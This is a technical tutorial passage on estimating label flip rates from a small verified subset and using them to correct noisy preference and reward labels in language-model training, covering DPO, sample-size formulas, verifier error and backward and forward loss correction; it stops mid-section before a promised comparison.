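# Correcting noisy preference and reward labels with flip rates estimated from a small trusted subset

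## Noisy preference and reward labels, and the idea of correcting for them

The last stages of training a large language model rely on labels that record which of two answers is better, or whether a single answer is good. People, other AI models or automatic checkers produce these labels, and training then makes the favoured kind of answer more likely. There can be hundreds of thousands of labels, most of which nobody checks, and some are wrong. To correct for the errors, a team carefully verifies a small sample, called the trusted subset, and estimates from it how often each kind of mistake occurs. The team then changes the training objective so that the effects of mistakes at those rates cancel out on average. This doesn't require knowing which of the remaining labels are wrong.

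### Two kinds of label and their uses

A pairwise preference records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The dataset stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. A pointwise binary reward labels a single response as good or bad, correct or incorrect, or safe or unsafe. Some pointwise labels are derived from ratings. For example, in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), helpfulness is scored from 0 to 4, and scores above the median count as good.

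A preference gives an order but no amount, so a model of choice has to turn it into scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each response a score r and sets

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 2.2 means response a wins about 90 percent of the time. A reward model is a network that outputs these scores. It is trained to minimise −log σ(Δ), where the margin Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, or policy, to raise its scores, less a penalty for drifting from a reference model, normally the policy's own starting point. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model.

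Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, set out the derivation. The policy π* that solves the reinforcement learning problem just described satisfies

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π_ref the reference model and Z(x) a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for one prompt, so Z(x) drops out. What remains, β times the log of the probability ratio, is the policy's implicit reward. The standard DPO loss is again −log σ(Δ), now with

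Δ = β log [π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log [π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)].

This loss handles wrong labels badly. Its slope with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − 1, which is close to zero when the model's ranking strongly matches the label and close to −1 when it strongly contradicts the label. If the model already ranks a mislabelled pair correctly by a wide margin, the loss therefore pushes Δ in the wrong direction with nearly its maximum strength. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, identify this weighting as one way DPO can amplify noise.

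A team can train a classifier on pointwise labels and use the classifier's output as the reward, or it can use each label directly as a reward of 1 or 0 in reinforcement learning. In the second case, the labels arrive during training, on outputs the policy has just produced.

### True labels, observed labels and the transition matrix

The observed label is the one in the large dataset. The true label is whatever the verification procedure is taken to establish, which the team has to define before estimating anything. For an arithmetic problem, the true label might be the correct answer; for helpfulness, it might be the majority verdict of three specialists with time to look things up.

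For pairs, the flip rate ε is the probability that the observed preference is the reverse of the true one. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write the observed preference probability as a mixture:

P_observed(a beats b) = (1 − ε) P(a beats b) + ε P(b beats a).

With a flip rate of ε = 0.2, a true probability of 90 percent that the better response is preferred becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent. A reward model that fits those data perfectly will put the two responses' scores 1.05 apart instead of the true 2.20. Liang and colleagues show that flips move every probability P towards one half by 2ε |P − ½|. As long as ε is below one half, the better response still wins more often than it loses, so the noise shrinks the gap between the scores without reversing their order. If ε is exactly one half, the labels carry no information.

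Papers define the true preference in two ways, which changes which labels count as errors in the flip rate ε. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues treat the true preference as a random draw from the Bradley-Terry model, so a rater who picks the slightly weaker of two close responses may have made no mistake. Wang and colleagues set the probability of the true preference to 1, so the same choice counts as noise.

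Pointwise labels need two numbers. The false positive rate ρ0 is the probability that a truly bad output gets the label good, and the false negative rate ρ1 is the probability that a truly good output gets the label bad. The transition matrix T arranges them with the true label in the rows and the observed label in the columns:

| | Observed: bad | Observed: good |
|---|---|---|
| **True: bad** | 1 − ρ0 | ρ0 |
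| **True: good** | ρ1 | 1 − ρ1 |

The two flip rates, ρ0 and ρ1, can vary independently. For example, a small set of software tests will pass many faulty programs but seldom fail a correct one. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a small study of image datasets in which one annotator judged whether labels were correct and the researchers already knew the answers. The annotator called none of the correct labels wrong but accepted 29 percent of the wrong ones (4 of 14). If "good" stands for a correct label, ρ0 is 0.29 and ρ1 is zero. The annotator's overall error rate of 14 percent is not a good estimate of either flip rate.

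For preference pairs, the two classes are "the first response is better" and "the second response is better". These names are arbitrary because, as Liang and colleagues point out, swapping the two responses changes the true label. If the order is random, only an effect of position itself can make errors more common in one class than in the other. Without such an effect, both off-diagonal entries of T equal ε.

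Presentation order sways some raters. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that three AI judges all favoured the second response shown, although the order was random and human raters chose the second response almost exactly half the time. The most biased judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked it in over 60 percent of cases. If the human choice is taken as correct, a judge that picks the second response 60 percent of the time must err 20 percentage points more often when the first response is better than when the second is. The judges disagreed with the human choice about 30 percent of the time overall, so the two error rates would be near 40 and 20 percent. In a dataset that records only the winner and the loser, the two rates are blended, and a single ε of 30 percent is correct for the set as a whole. A team that also recorded the order can estimate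 both rates.

### How much noise real datasets contain

Recent papers, including those by Wang and colleagues and Liang and colleagues, often say that 20 to 40 percent of preference pairs are noisy. The range goes back to *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, where Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) compiled it from other papers rather than measuring it themselves. They call a preference noisy when it disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's verdict. Most entries in their table concern AI judges and reward models. For human labels they cite 19 to 37 percent, which they attribute to crowd workers answering MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions for chat models.

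The 19 and 37 percent figures come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which did not measure an error rate for its human raters. Its 58 raters were mostly graduate students, whom the study counts as experts rather than crowd workers. Pairs of raters agreed on 81 percent of votes with ties excluded and 63 percent with ties included, so they disagreed on 19 and 37 percent. The 15 to 34 percent that Gao and colleagues list for AI judges on MT-Bench is likewise the rate at which GPT-4 disagreed with the same raters, since it agreed with them on 85 and 66 percent of votes. All four numbers measure disagreement, which differs from error because two raters can make the same mistake on an ambiguous item, as *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) discusses, or can disagree without either being mistaken.

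The second possibility is common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found opposed preferences on 39 percent of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often several to a pair. Taste in length played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref cases and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases. Faults in a response, which a rater can easily miss, played a part in 14 and 24 percent, and only these cases look much like labelling error.

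Some datasets show far less disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains 40,476 comparisons, more than half of them from specialists in science, programming or particular languages. It reports a weighted kappa of 0.890, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues computed 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref. Filtering may explain part of the gap, because their HelpSteer2 figure includes the high-disagreement items that the published dataset leaves out.

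People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68 percent). Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's recorded preferences and found that 91 percent of the swaps went unnoticed. These results suggest that for some pairs there may be no stable preference for a verifier to recover. They are not error rates, because neither study had a ground truth to compare with.

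The closest thing to a large-scale error estimate is for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of 160,800 training comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro examine randomly drawn records, each beside the similar record that most contradicted it. The model flagged errors in 14.9 percent of the training records and 18.4 percent of the test records. These are an AI model's judgements, and they are shaky, since models from three companies all gave the same verdict on only 48 percent of the test pairs. On the same test set, the language models they tried disagreed with the human label about 37 percent of the time.

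Pan and colleagues give a higher figure for HH-RLHF, 38.97 percent, which is the share of labels flagged by Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels at odds with a model's predictions. No human verified the flags. They count 321,600 samples, exactly two per training pair, which suggests that they labelled each chosen response good and each rejected one bad. The "bad" label on a decent response that lost to a better one would then look like a mistake. Cleanlab also flagged 1.44 percent of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and 47.77 percent of SHP, a set of human preferences.

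Published noise rates for HH-RLHF alone range from 15 to 39 percent, depending on how noise is measured, so a borrowed rate is a poor substitute for one measured on the dataset being corrected. The difference matters because the error bound that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove for their corrected loss grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the noise rate. This factor is 1.4 at 15 percent and 4.5 at 39 percent. Uncorrected noise also does more damage per added point when the noise rate is already high. Gao and colleagues treated a large reward model's rankings as the truth and added errors at chosen rates. Below 30 percent noise, adding ten percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting version by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Standard pairwise accuracy may not reveal the damage, since it hardly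 changed when Wu corrupted enough labels, between a sixth and a third, to halve the reward signal.

### The procedure in outline

A team first draws a random sample from the large dataset and establishes its true labels. The team compares these with the observed labels to estimate the flip rate ε, or the separate rates ρ0 and ρ1. It then uses the estimates to correct the training loss, or the reward during reinforcement learning.

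Suppose the image annotator described above calls 20 percent of a dataset's labels wrong. That annotator raises no false alarms but misses 29 percent of the wrong labels, so the real share is 0.20/(1 − 0.29), or about 28 percent. A corrected loss applies the same reasoning to each training example. The general divisor is 1 − ρ0 − ρ1, and the method becomes fragile as this approaches zero. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a pair of AI judges flagged only 1 of 14 labels that the annotator had called wrong. Their divisor was 0.06, which multiplies any sampling error by about 17, and the study marks the resulting estimate as unstable.

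Correcting labels with one set of flip rates assumes instance-independent noise, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label and not on the prompt or output. There are good reasons to doubt this for preferences. *CleanRM* (2026) argues that noise rates differ substantially between samples. The participants who judged pairs twice kept 73.9 percent of their strong preferences and 58.6 percent of their slight ones. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with human raters rose from 70 percent to nearly 100 percent as the quality gap between the two models being compared widened. A team therefore has to test whether one set of rates fits all of its examples, and estimate separate rates where it does not. It also has to keep checking during training, because the policy may start to write outputs unlike any in the verified sample, for which the old rates may not hold.

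## Drawing the trusted subset and estimating the flip rates

For preferences, the team needs to define the true label carefully, because competent people can prefer different responses. The estimated flip rate depends on how the team treats those differences.

### What the true label stands for

Suppose 75 percent of competent judges prefer response A, the rest prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake. Two judges picked at random will still disagree 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5 percent of the time.

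If the team defines the true label as the majority verdict, every label from the minority camp counts as an error and the flip rate is 25 percent. The flip rate is zero if the team instead defines the true label as one draw from the population, because no label is then wrong. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses a definition of this kind, in which the ground truth for a pair is the share of the population that prefers each response. A team that checks each label against one fresh judge, and treats that judge as infallible, will measure a flip rate of 37.5 percent.

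These three numbers lead to very different corrections. Rearranging the mixture formula for noisy preferences gives the true probability that A wins:

p = (P_observed − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

The observed probability here is 0.75. Correcting it with ε = 0 leaves it at 0.75, so the model learns that a quarter of people prefer B. With ε = 0.25 it becomes 1, which is right if the target is the majority verdict. With ε = 0.375 it becomes 1.5, which is not a valid probability. A team that wants its model to reflect the division of opinion must therefore count only raters' slips as errors, for example by asking the original raters to reconsider their choices with more time.

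The labels alone don't show how much of the disagreement is error. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that one anonymous forced choice per annotator reveals only the overall split. An even split could come from people who each choose at random, from two firmly opposed camps, or from people who all see a tie and have to pick something. Asking the same people twice separates the opposed camps from the other cases. In the example above, different judges disagree 37.5 percent of the time, but the same judge never changes his or her answer because each has a settled view. If every judge instead chose A with probability 0.75 on each occasion, both rates would be 37.5 percent. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent given that person's views, so the team should leave enough time for people to forget their first answer.

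Some pairs have no true winner, and offering a "no preference" option reveals these ties. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a method for training on noisy preferences, sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied. A team can likewise separate the ties in its trusted subset, estimate ε on the remaining pairs, and report the share of ties.

The definition also affects which examples look noisy. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* compares errors against a shared consensus with errors against each annotator's own self-evaluation. Ambiguous items had more errors than unambiguous ones when judged against the consensus, but their odds of an error were about a third lower than those of unambiguous items when judged against the self-evaluations. Almost all the variation in errors against the self-evaluations was between annotators rather than between documents.

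The majority label for a pair depends on who the annotators are. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses the MultiPref dataset, in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged every pair. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. Jha treats this as a minimum, because internal agreement selects the easier pairs. Over the whole dataset, the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1 percent of pairs, so one expert's opinion is a poor substitute for that of the experts as a group. Three AI judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. If a team wants expert judgement as its standard, using such a model to check labels would shift that standard slightly towards the crowd.

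Larger panels help less than one might expect on contested pairs. When opinion splits 75–25, a single judge gives the majority view 75 percent of the time, a panel of three 84 percent and a panel of five 90 percent. Even a careful panel therefore makes errors, and the team needs to measure how often.

### Drawing and checking the sample

The sample should be drawn at random from the dataset that the team wants to correct. Existing collections of "hard" or "interesting" cases are a bad substitute because wrong labels are more common in them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found wrong labels on 11.1 percent of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled twice, and on 61 percent of the 1,892 images that all 66 image classifiers got wrong. A team that verified only the pairs on which its reward model contradicts the label would probably overestimate the flip rate for the same reason.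 *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) likewise assumes that trusted examples come from the same distribution as the rest of the data.

For each sampled example, the team keeps the observed label next to the verified one. Many cleaning projects overwrite the old label and lose the evidence of how the errors arose. Without the observed labels, the team would have to predict them with a classifier trained on the noisy data, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. The team should also keep each verifier's individual verdict. Jha tried to repeat the comparison of experts and crowds on two more datasets but could not, because one publishes only averaged scores and in the other no two people rated the same item.

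The verifiers must not see the observed label. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 people marked the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Those who saw suggestions from a language model adopted them often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly, and they worked no faster. Language models also appeared to perform better when the researchers scored them against the labels made with suggestions. In a trusted subset, verifiers who lean towards the observed label will miss errors, so the estimated flip rate will be too low. For preferences, the team should also shuffle the two responses, since many files list the chosen one first.

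*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers from text, shows annotators the model's output only after they have made their own judgement. An expert then reviews the cases where the annotators and the model disagree. This kind of review corrects the verifiers' slips, but the expert never rechecks cases where the verifier and the original rater made the same mistake. The estimated flip rates are therefore slightly too low, even when the mistakes are independent.

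Verifiers will be unable to decide some cases, and dropping them can bias the estimate. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the annotator checked 200 images from ImageNet-A, a benchmark of difficult photographs, and marked 60 as unclear. Of the remaining 140 images, 10 percent had a wrong label. The error rate across all 200 could therefore be anywhere from 7 percent, if every unclear label is right, to 37 percent, if every one is wrong. A team can narrow this range by sending the undecided cases to better-informed judges.

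The team has to keep part of the trusted subset out of both estimation and training, so that it can later test whether the correction worked. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) reports a related problem in estimating a flip rate from a reward model's predictions. The estimate is too low when it uses the comparisons the model was trained on, because the model's predictions match the wrong labels it has fitted. The paper therefore fits the model on four fifths of the comparisons and estimates the rate on the rest. A team that wants 1,000 pairs for estimation might draw 1,500 and set 500 aside before anyone looks at the results. With those 500, it could measure an accuracy near 80 percent to within 3.5 points.

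### Estimating the rates by counting

Suppose a team verifies 1,000 randomly drawn outputs and finds that 600 are truly good and 400 truly bad. Crossing the true labels with the observed ones gives:

| | Labelled bad | Labelled good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly bad** | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| **Truly good** | 60 | 540 | 600 |

Each rate is a count divided by its row total. The false positive rate ρ0 is 100/400 = 0.25, and the false negative rate ρ1 is 60/600 = 0.10. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same counts to measure the error rates of AI judges. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a proportion p from n cases is

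1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Here n is the row total, which gives ρ0 = 0.25 ± 0.042 and ρ1 = 0.10 ± 0.024. The two rates come from separate rows, so the error in the divisor 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 is the square root of the sum of their squared errors, and the divisor is 0.65 ± 0.049.

The same numbers can be used to recover the true share of good outputs. Of the 1,000 outputs, 640 are labeled good, and (0.64 − 0.25)/0.65 = 0.60. Lee and colleagues show that this calculation still works when good outputs are more common in the large dataset than in the verified sample. It requires only that the chance of each kind of error, given the true label, is the same in both. The share of "good" labels that are correct, here 540 out of 640, can differ between the two because it depends on the proportion of good outputs.

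Sampling by observed label can bias the estimated flip rates. Suppose the team verifies 500 outputs labelled good and 500 labelled bad from the same dataset. On average, about 78 of the 500 labelled good will be truly bad, and about 83 of the 500 labelled bad will be truly good. The unweighted counts then give ρ0 = 0.16 and ρ1 = 0.16, although the real values are 0.25 and 0.10. Weighting each verified output by one over its probability of selection corrects the bias. An output labelled good then counts 1.8 times as much as one labelled bad, and the estimates become 0.25 and 0.10. The team can't do this if nobody recorded the selection probabilities.

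*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) uses this weighting in an audit that sends experts to the groups of records where corrections are hardest to predict. Every unchecked record keeps some chance of selection, because weighting cannot compensate for records that had no chance of being selected.

Oversampling some groups can make an estimate less accurate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice exam, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when they took equal numbers from each group and 2.46 points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size. By the standard formula, a plain random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, so taking equal numbers was worse than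 not grouping the answers at all.

For preferences, suppose the verified winner differs from the observed winner in 200 of 1,000 random pairs. The estimated flip rate is ε = 200/1,000 = 0.20, and the margin formula gives ±0.025.

The formula needs adjusting for small counts. If a team checks 50 truly good outputs and finds no errors, the formula gives an error rate of 0 ± 0, though 50 cases can't rule out a small error rate. Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before computing the rate, which turns 0 out of 50 into 1 out of 52 and gives an upper limit of about 6 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested calibration sets averaging 20, 100 and 200 labels, and computes its intervals on the log-odds scale, which keeps them between 0 and 1. For the image annotator, who missed 4 of 14 wrong labels, the log-odds interval runs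 from 11 to 56 percent, which is too wide to show much more than that the annotator misses some.

The margin also assumes that the cases are independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that when seven AI judges rated the same items repeatedly, the correlations were strong enough to invalidate the ordinary formula. Ten verdicts from one model on one output provide much less information than ten verified outputs. Errors can also be correlated when many pairs share a prompt. If the sample contains five pairs for each of 200 prompts, and the errors within a prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 pairs carry as much information as 1,000/(1 + 4 × 0.2) ≈ 556 independent ones. The margin on ε grows from 0.025 to 0.033. Drawing one pair per prompt avoids this loss.

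### Precision and sample size

The corrected preference loss has a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which magnifies errors in the estimate of ε. With ε = 0.20 ± 0.025, the factor lies between about 1.5 and 1.8. If the same sample size had given ε = 0.40, the margin would be 0.03 and the factor would range from about 3.8 to 7.1.

To find the sample size for a wanted margin m, set m equal to 1.96 √(ε(1 − ε)/n) and solve for n:

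n = 1.96² × ε(1 − ε) / m².

A margin of error of 0.025 at ε = 0.20 requires about 980 pairs, and halving the margin requires four times as many. The team doesn't know ε beforehand, so it can estimate it from a pilot sample or assume 0.5, which gives the largest sample size.

A more useful target may be the precision of the factor itself. A small error m in ε changes 1/(1 − 2ε) by a fraction 2m/(1 − 2ε). If the team will accept a relative error of s, it needs m = s(1 − 2ε)/2, and therefore

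n = 4 × 1.96² × ε(1 − ε) / [s²(1 − 2ε)²].

The number of pairs rises steeply as ε approaches one half:

| Flip rate ε | Factor 1/(1 − 2ε) | Pairs for ε ± 0.025 | Pairs for the factor ± 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.25 | 550 | 220 |
| 0.20 | 1.67 | 980 | 680 |
| 0.30 | 2.50 | 1,290 | 2,020 |
| 0.40 | 5.00 | 1,480 | 9,220 |

A team with a flip rate of 0.40 may do better to spend its money on cleaner labels than on measuring the noise.

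For pointwise labels, the rarer class limits the precision. If only 5 percent of outputs are truly bad, 1,000 random outputs contain about 50 of them, and an estimate of ρ0 = 0.25 has a margin of 0.12. A margin of 0.042 would require 400 truly bad outputs, or 8,000 random draws. Oversampling outputs labelled bad, then weighting the results to correct for it, can reduce the number of checks needed. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of ten examples per class to decide how to divide the remaining sample between the classes. Choi and colleagues point out that nobody knows an output's true class before checking it, so filling a quota for each class takes extra checks.

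In the running example, the split between truly bad and truly good outputs makes little difference. The best split of 1,000 outputs, about 590 truly bad and 410 truly good, would narrow the margin on the divisor only from 0.049 to 0.045.

These formulas are approximations, and they assume that the team fixed the sample size in advance. A team that recomputes the interval after every batch and stops when the result looks right will have less than 95 percent confidence. Lin and colleagues construct intervals that stay valid whenever the checking stops. They tested them on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, aiming to measure the error rate to within 2 percentage points. The standard formula required 1,481 expert reviews, even with the true variance supplied. Serfling's inequality, which avoids the approximation, required 4,154. An older method that allows early stopping took a median of 4,021,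 and theirs took 603. Their method needs fewer reviews than the standard formula because it predicts corrections from the recorded species and the camera's location. Preference data would allow a comparable reduction only if something recorded about each pair, such as the rater or the topic, predicts errors equally well.

### Correcting for the verifiers' own mistakes

The counts so far treat the verifiers as always right. Suppose instead that a verifier names the wrong winner with probability g, independently of whether the observed label is wrong. The verifier and the label disagree when exactly one of them is mistaken, so the disagreement rate d is

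d = ε(1 − g) + (1 − ε)g.

Solving for the flip rate gives

ε = (d − g) / (1 − 2g).

If the verifiers who disagreed with 200 of the 1,000 labels err 5 percent of the time, then ε = (0.20 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.167. The correction factor 1/(1 − 2ε) falls from 1.67 to 1.5.

Mistakes by the verifiers also distort pointwise rates. If the verifiers in the earlier example misjudge 5 percent of the 600 good outputs and 5 percent of the 400 bad ones, they will pass 590 outputs as good, including 20 that are bad. Of these 590, 72 will have the label "bad", so ρ1 will appear to be 0.12 instead of 0.10. The same calculation gives 0.30 for ρ0 instead of 0.25. The divisor falls from 0.65 to 0.58, so the team will overcorrect. Choi and colleagues give equations that correct for this when the verifiers' two error rates are available.

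The team can measure g by having senior judges settle a sample of cases that the verifiers have already checked. Choi and colleagues note that one imperfect verdict per output doesn't determine the true rate without such a sample, repeated judgements or further assumptions. The uncertainty in g then adds to the uncertainty in ε. If g is estimated at 0.05 from 10 mistakes in 200 settled pairs, the estimate becomes ε = 0.167 ± 0.035. Verifying unlimited further pairs would reduce the margin only to 0.022, because that much comes from the uncertainty in g.

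Uncertainty from a small control sample can outweigh all the other uncertainty in a corrected estimate. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the annotator marked 41 percent of 143 images from sketches and similar sources as mislabelled, with an interval of 33 to 48 percent. Correcting for the annotator's miss rate, which was estimated from only 14 known errors, raised the estimate to 57 percent and widened the interval to 40 to 90 percent.

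AI models are appealing as verifiers because they can check thousands of cases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an AI judge labels a large set, and both the judge and humans label a small set to estimate how often the judge errs. The resulting intervals can be trustworthy. Lee and colleagues used a tenth of the human votes for calibration when estimating models' win rates in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two answers. Their 95 percent intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99 percent of trials.

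However, these intervals are often wider than the team could have gotten by using the same human labels for direct checking. None of the seven AI judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena beat direct human checking. Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers to the same exam, and only 6 of the 56 combinations would have reduced the number of human labels needed. None did on a second exam that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. When most answers are correct, a judge can score well by accepting nearly all of them while being little help in finding the errors. Most labels in a preference dataset are also correct, so the same problem is likely there.

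An AI judge's error rates don't always carry over to new material either. *Hard or Mislabeled?* corrected two AI judges' verdicts on ImageNet-A using their error rates from other images, and estimated that 0 to 3 percent of the images were mislabelled. The human annotator, working blind, found that 10 percent were.

All these corrections assume that the verifiers and the original raters make their mistakes independently. For human coders, *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) says this requires errors to come from inattention and be unrelated to the content. Preference labels can violate this assumption in many ways. For example, a long, confident answer with a buried mistake may fool both the rater and the verifier. *JABER* (2026) lists response length and presentation order among the influences AI judges share, and notes that judges with common training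 data or prompts tend to err together.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly AI judges' errors are correlated. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each with 100 human verdicts for comparison. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for independent judges of the same quality. Kohli calculates that the panel was worth about two independent votes, and finds the same for preference pairs. A panel of AI models is therefore a doubtful way to verify observed labels that other AI models produced.

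Shared mistakes hide errors, since a verifier who repeats the rater's mistake appears to confirm the label. If b is the share of pairs on which both are wrong, then

ε = d − g + 2b.

If rater and verifier errors are independent, b equals ε × g, which is 0.008 in the example with d = 0.20 and g = 0.05. Without that assumption, b can be anywhere from 0 to 0.05, so the flip rate can be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 and the correction factor from 1.4 to 2.0. A larger sample of the same kind would not narrow these ranges. To find b, the team needs judges with evidence that the raters and verifiers lacked, such as the result of running the code or the source that an answer cites. Those judges must also check a random sample of the cases where rater and verifier agreed, because the two agree when they make the same mistake.

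## Backward and forward loss correction

Once a team has its transition matrix T, it can correct the training loss in two ways. Backward correction changes the loss for each observed label so that the effects of labelling errors cancel on average. Forward correction instead converts the model's probabilities for the true label into probabilities for the observed label, then compares those with the observed labels. The derivations below assume that T is known exactly and that the noise is instance-independent.

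In the running example, ρ0 is 0.25 and ρ1 is 0.10. Suppose a classifier gives an output a probability p of being good. The usual cross-entropy loss is L(good) = −log p if the label is "good" and L(bad) = −log(1 − p) if the label is "bad". At p = 0.9 these are 0.105 and 2.303. A truly good output is labeled "bad" 10 percent of the time, so its average loss on the noisy labels is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325, compared with 0.105 on the true label.

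### Backward correction

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out the correction for two classes. They looked for two new losses, here B(good) and B(bad), whose average over the noise equals the clean loss. This gives one equation for truly good outputs and one for truly bad ones:

(1 − ρ1) B(good) + ρ1 B(bad) = L(good)

ρ0 B(good) + (1 − ρ0) B(bad) = L(bad)

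To eliminate B(bad), multiply the upper equation by 1 − ρ0 and the lower one by ρ1, then subtract. The factor left in front of B(good) is (1 − ρ0)(1 − ρ1) − ρ0ρ1, which simplifies to 1 − ρ0 − ρ1. This is the determinant of T, and the same divisor that appeared when estimating the true share of good outputs. The solution is

B(good) = [(1 − ρ0) L(good) − ρ1 L(bad)] / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

B(bad) = [(1 − ρ1) L(bad) − ρ0 L(good)] / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1).

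In the example, the divisor is 0.65, so

B(good) = 1.154 L(good) − 0.154 L(bad)

B(bad) = 1.385 L(bad) − 0.385 L(good).

At p = 0.9, an observed "good" has a corrected loss of −0.233 and an observed "bad" has a corrected loss of 3.148. The average is 0.9 × (−0.233) + 0.1 × 3.148 = 0.105 for a truly good output and 0.25 × (−0.233) + 0.75 × 3.148 = 2.303 for a truly bad one. Both averages equal the clean loss.

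The loss for an observed "good" subtracts a multiple of ρ1, the rate at which good outputs get the label "bad", to compensate for those mislabeled outputs. Of every 100 truly good outputs, 10 have the label "bad" and together add 13.85 L(bad) to the total loss. The 90 with the label "good" each subtract 0.154 L(bad), which removes the same amount.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the method to any number of classes. Let L be a column containing the loss for each possible label. The corrected losses are B = T⁻¹L, where T⁻¹ is the inverse of T. The proof takes two lines. For an example whose true label is i, the average corrected loss over the possible observed labels j is

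Σ_j T_ij B_j = (TB)_i

= (T T⁻¹ L)_i = L_i.

This property, called unbiasedness, holds for every prediction and loss function, so with unlimited data the model that minimises the corrected loss on noisy labels also minimises the ordinary loss on clean ones. The matrix must have an inverse, which for two classes means that ρ0 + ρ1 can't equal 1.

### Forward correction

Patrini and colleagues adapted forward correction from an earlier network design in which an extra layer learns to imitate the noise. If the model's probability of "good" is p, the probability that the observed label is "good" should be

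(1 − ρ1) p + ρ0 (1 − p).

At p = 0.9, the probability of observing "good" is 0.81 + 0.025 = 0.835. The forward loss is −log 0.835 = 0.180 for an observed "good" and −log 0.165 = 1.802 for an observed "bad". With more classes, p becomes a column of probabilities and the forward loss for observed label j is −log (Tᵀp)_j, where Tᵀ is the transpose of T (its rows and columns exchanged). After training, the team uses p directly and no longer needs T.

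This works because average cross-entropy is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the actual ones. If η is the vector of true label probabilities for some output, the observed labels have probabilities Tᵀη, so the minimum is at Tᵀp = Tᵀη. Since T is invertible, p = η.

This guarantee is weaker than unbiasedness because it covers only the minimizer of the loss. At p = 0.9, the forward loss for a truly good output averages 0.9 × 0.180 + 0.1 × 1.802 = 0.342, compared with a clean loss of 0.105. The model must also be flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. If it isn't, forward correction can converge to a different model than clean labels would produce, even with unlimited data. The proof also requires a loss that is smallest at the true probabilities, such as cross-entropy, which backward correction does not require.

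The two corrections also push the model differently during training. The slope of each loss with respect to the model's raw score (the log-odds of "good") equals p minus a target. Without correction, the target is 1 for an observed "good" and 0 for an observed "bad". At p = 0.9, the three losses compare as follows:

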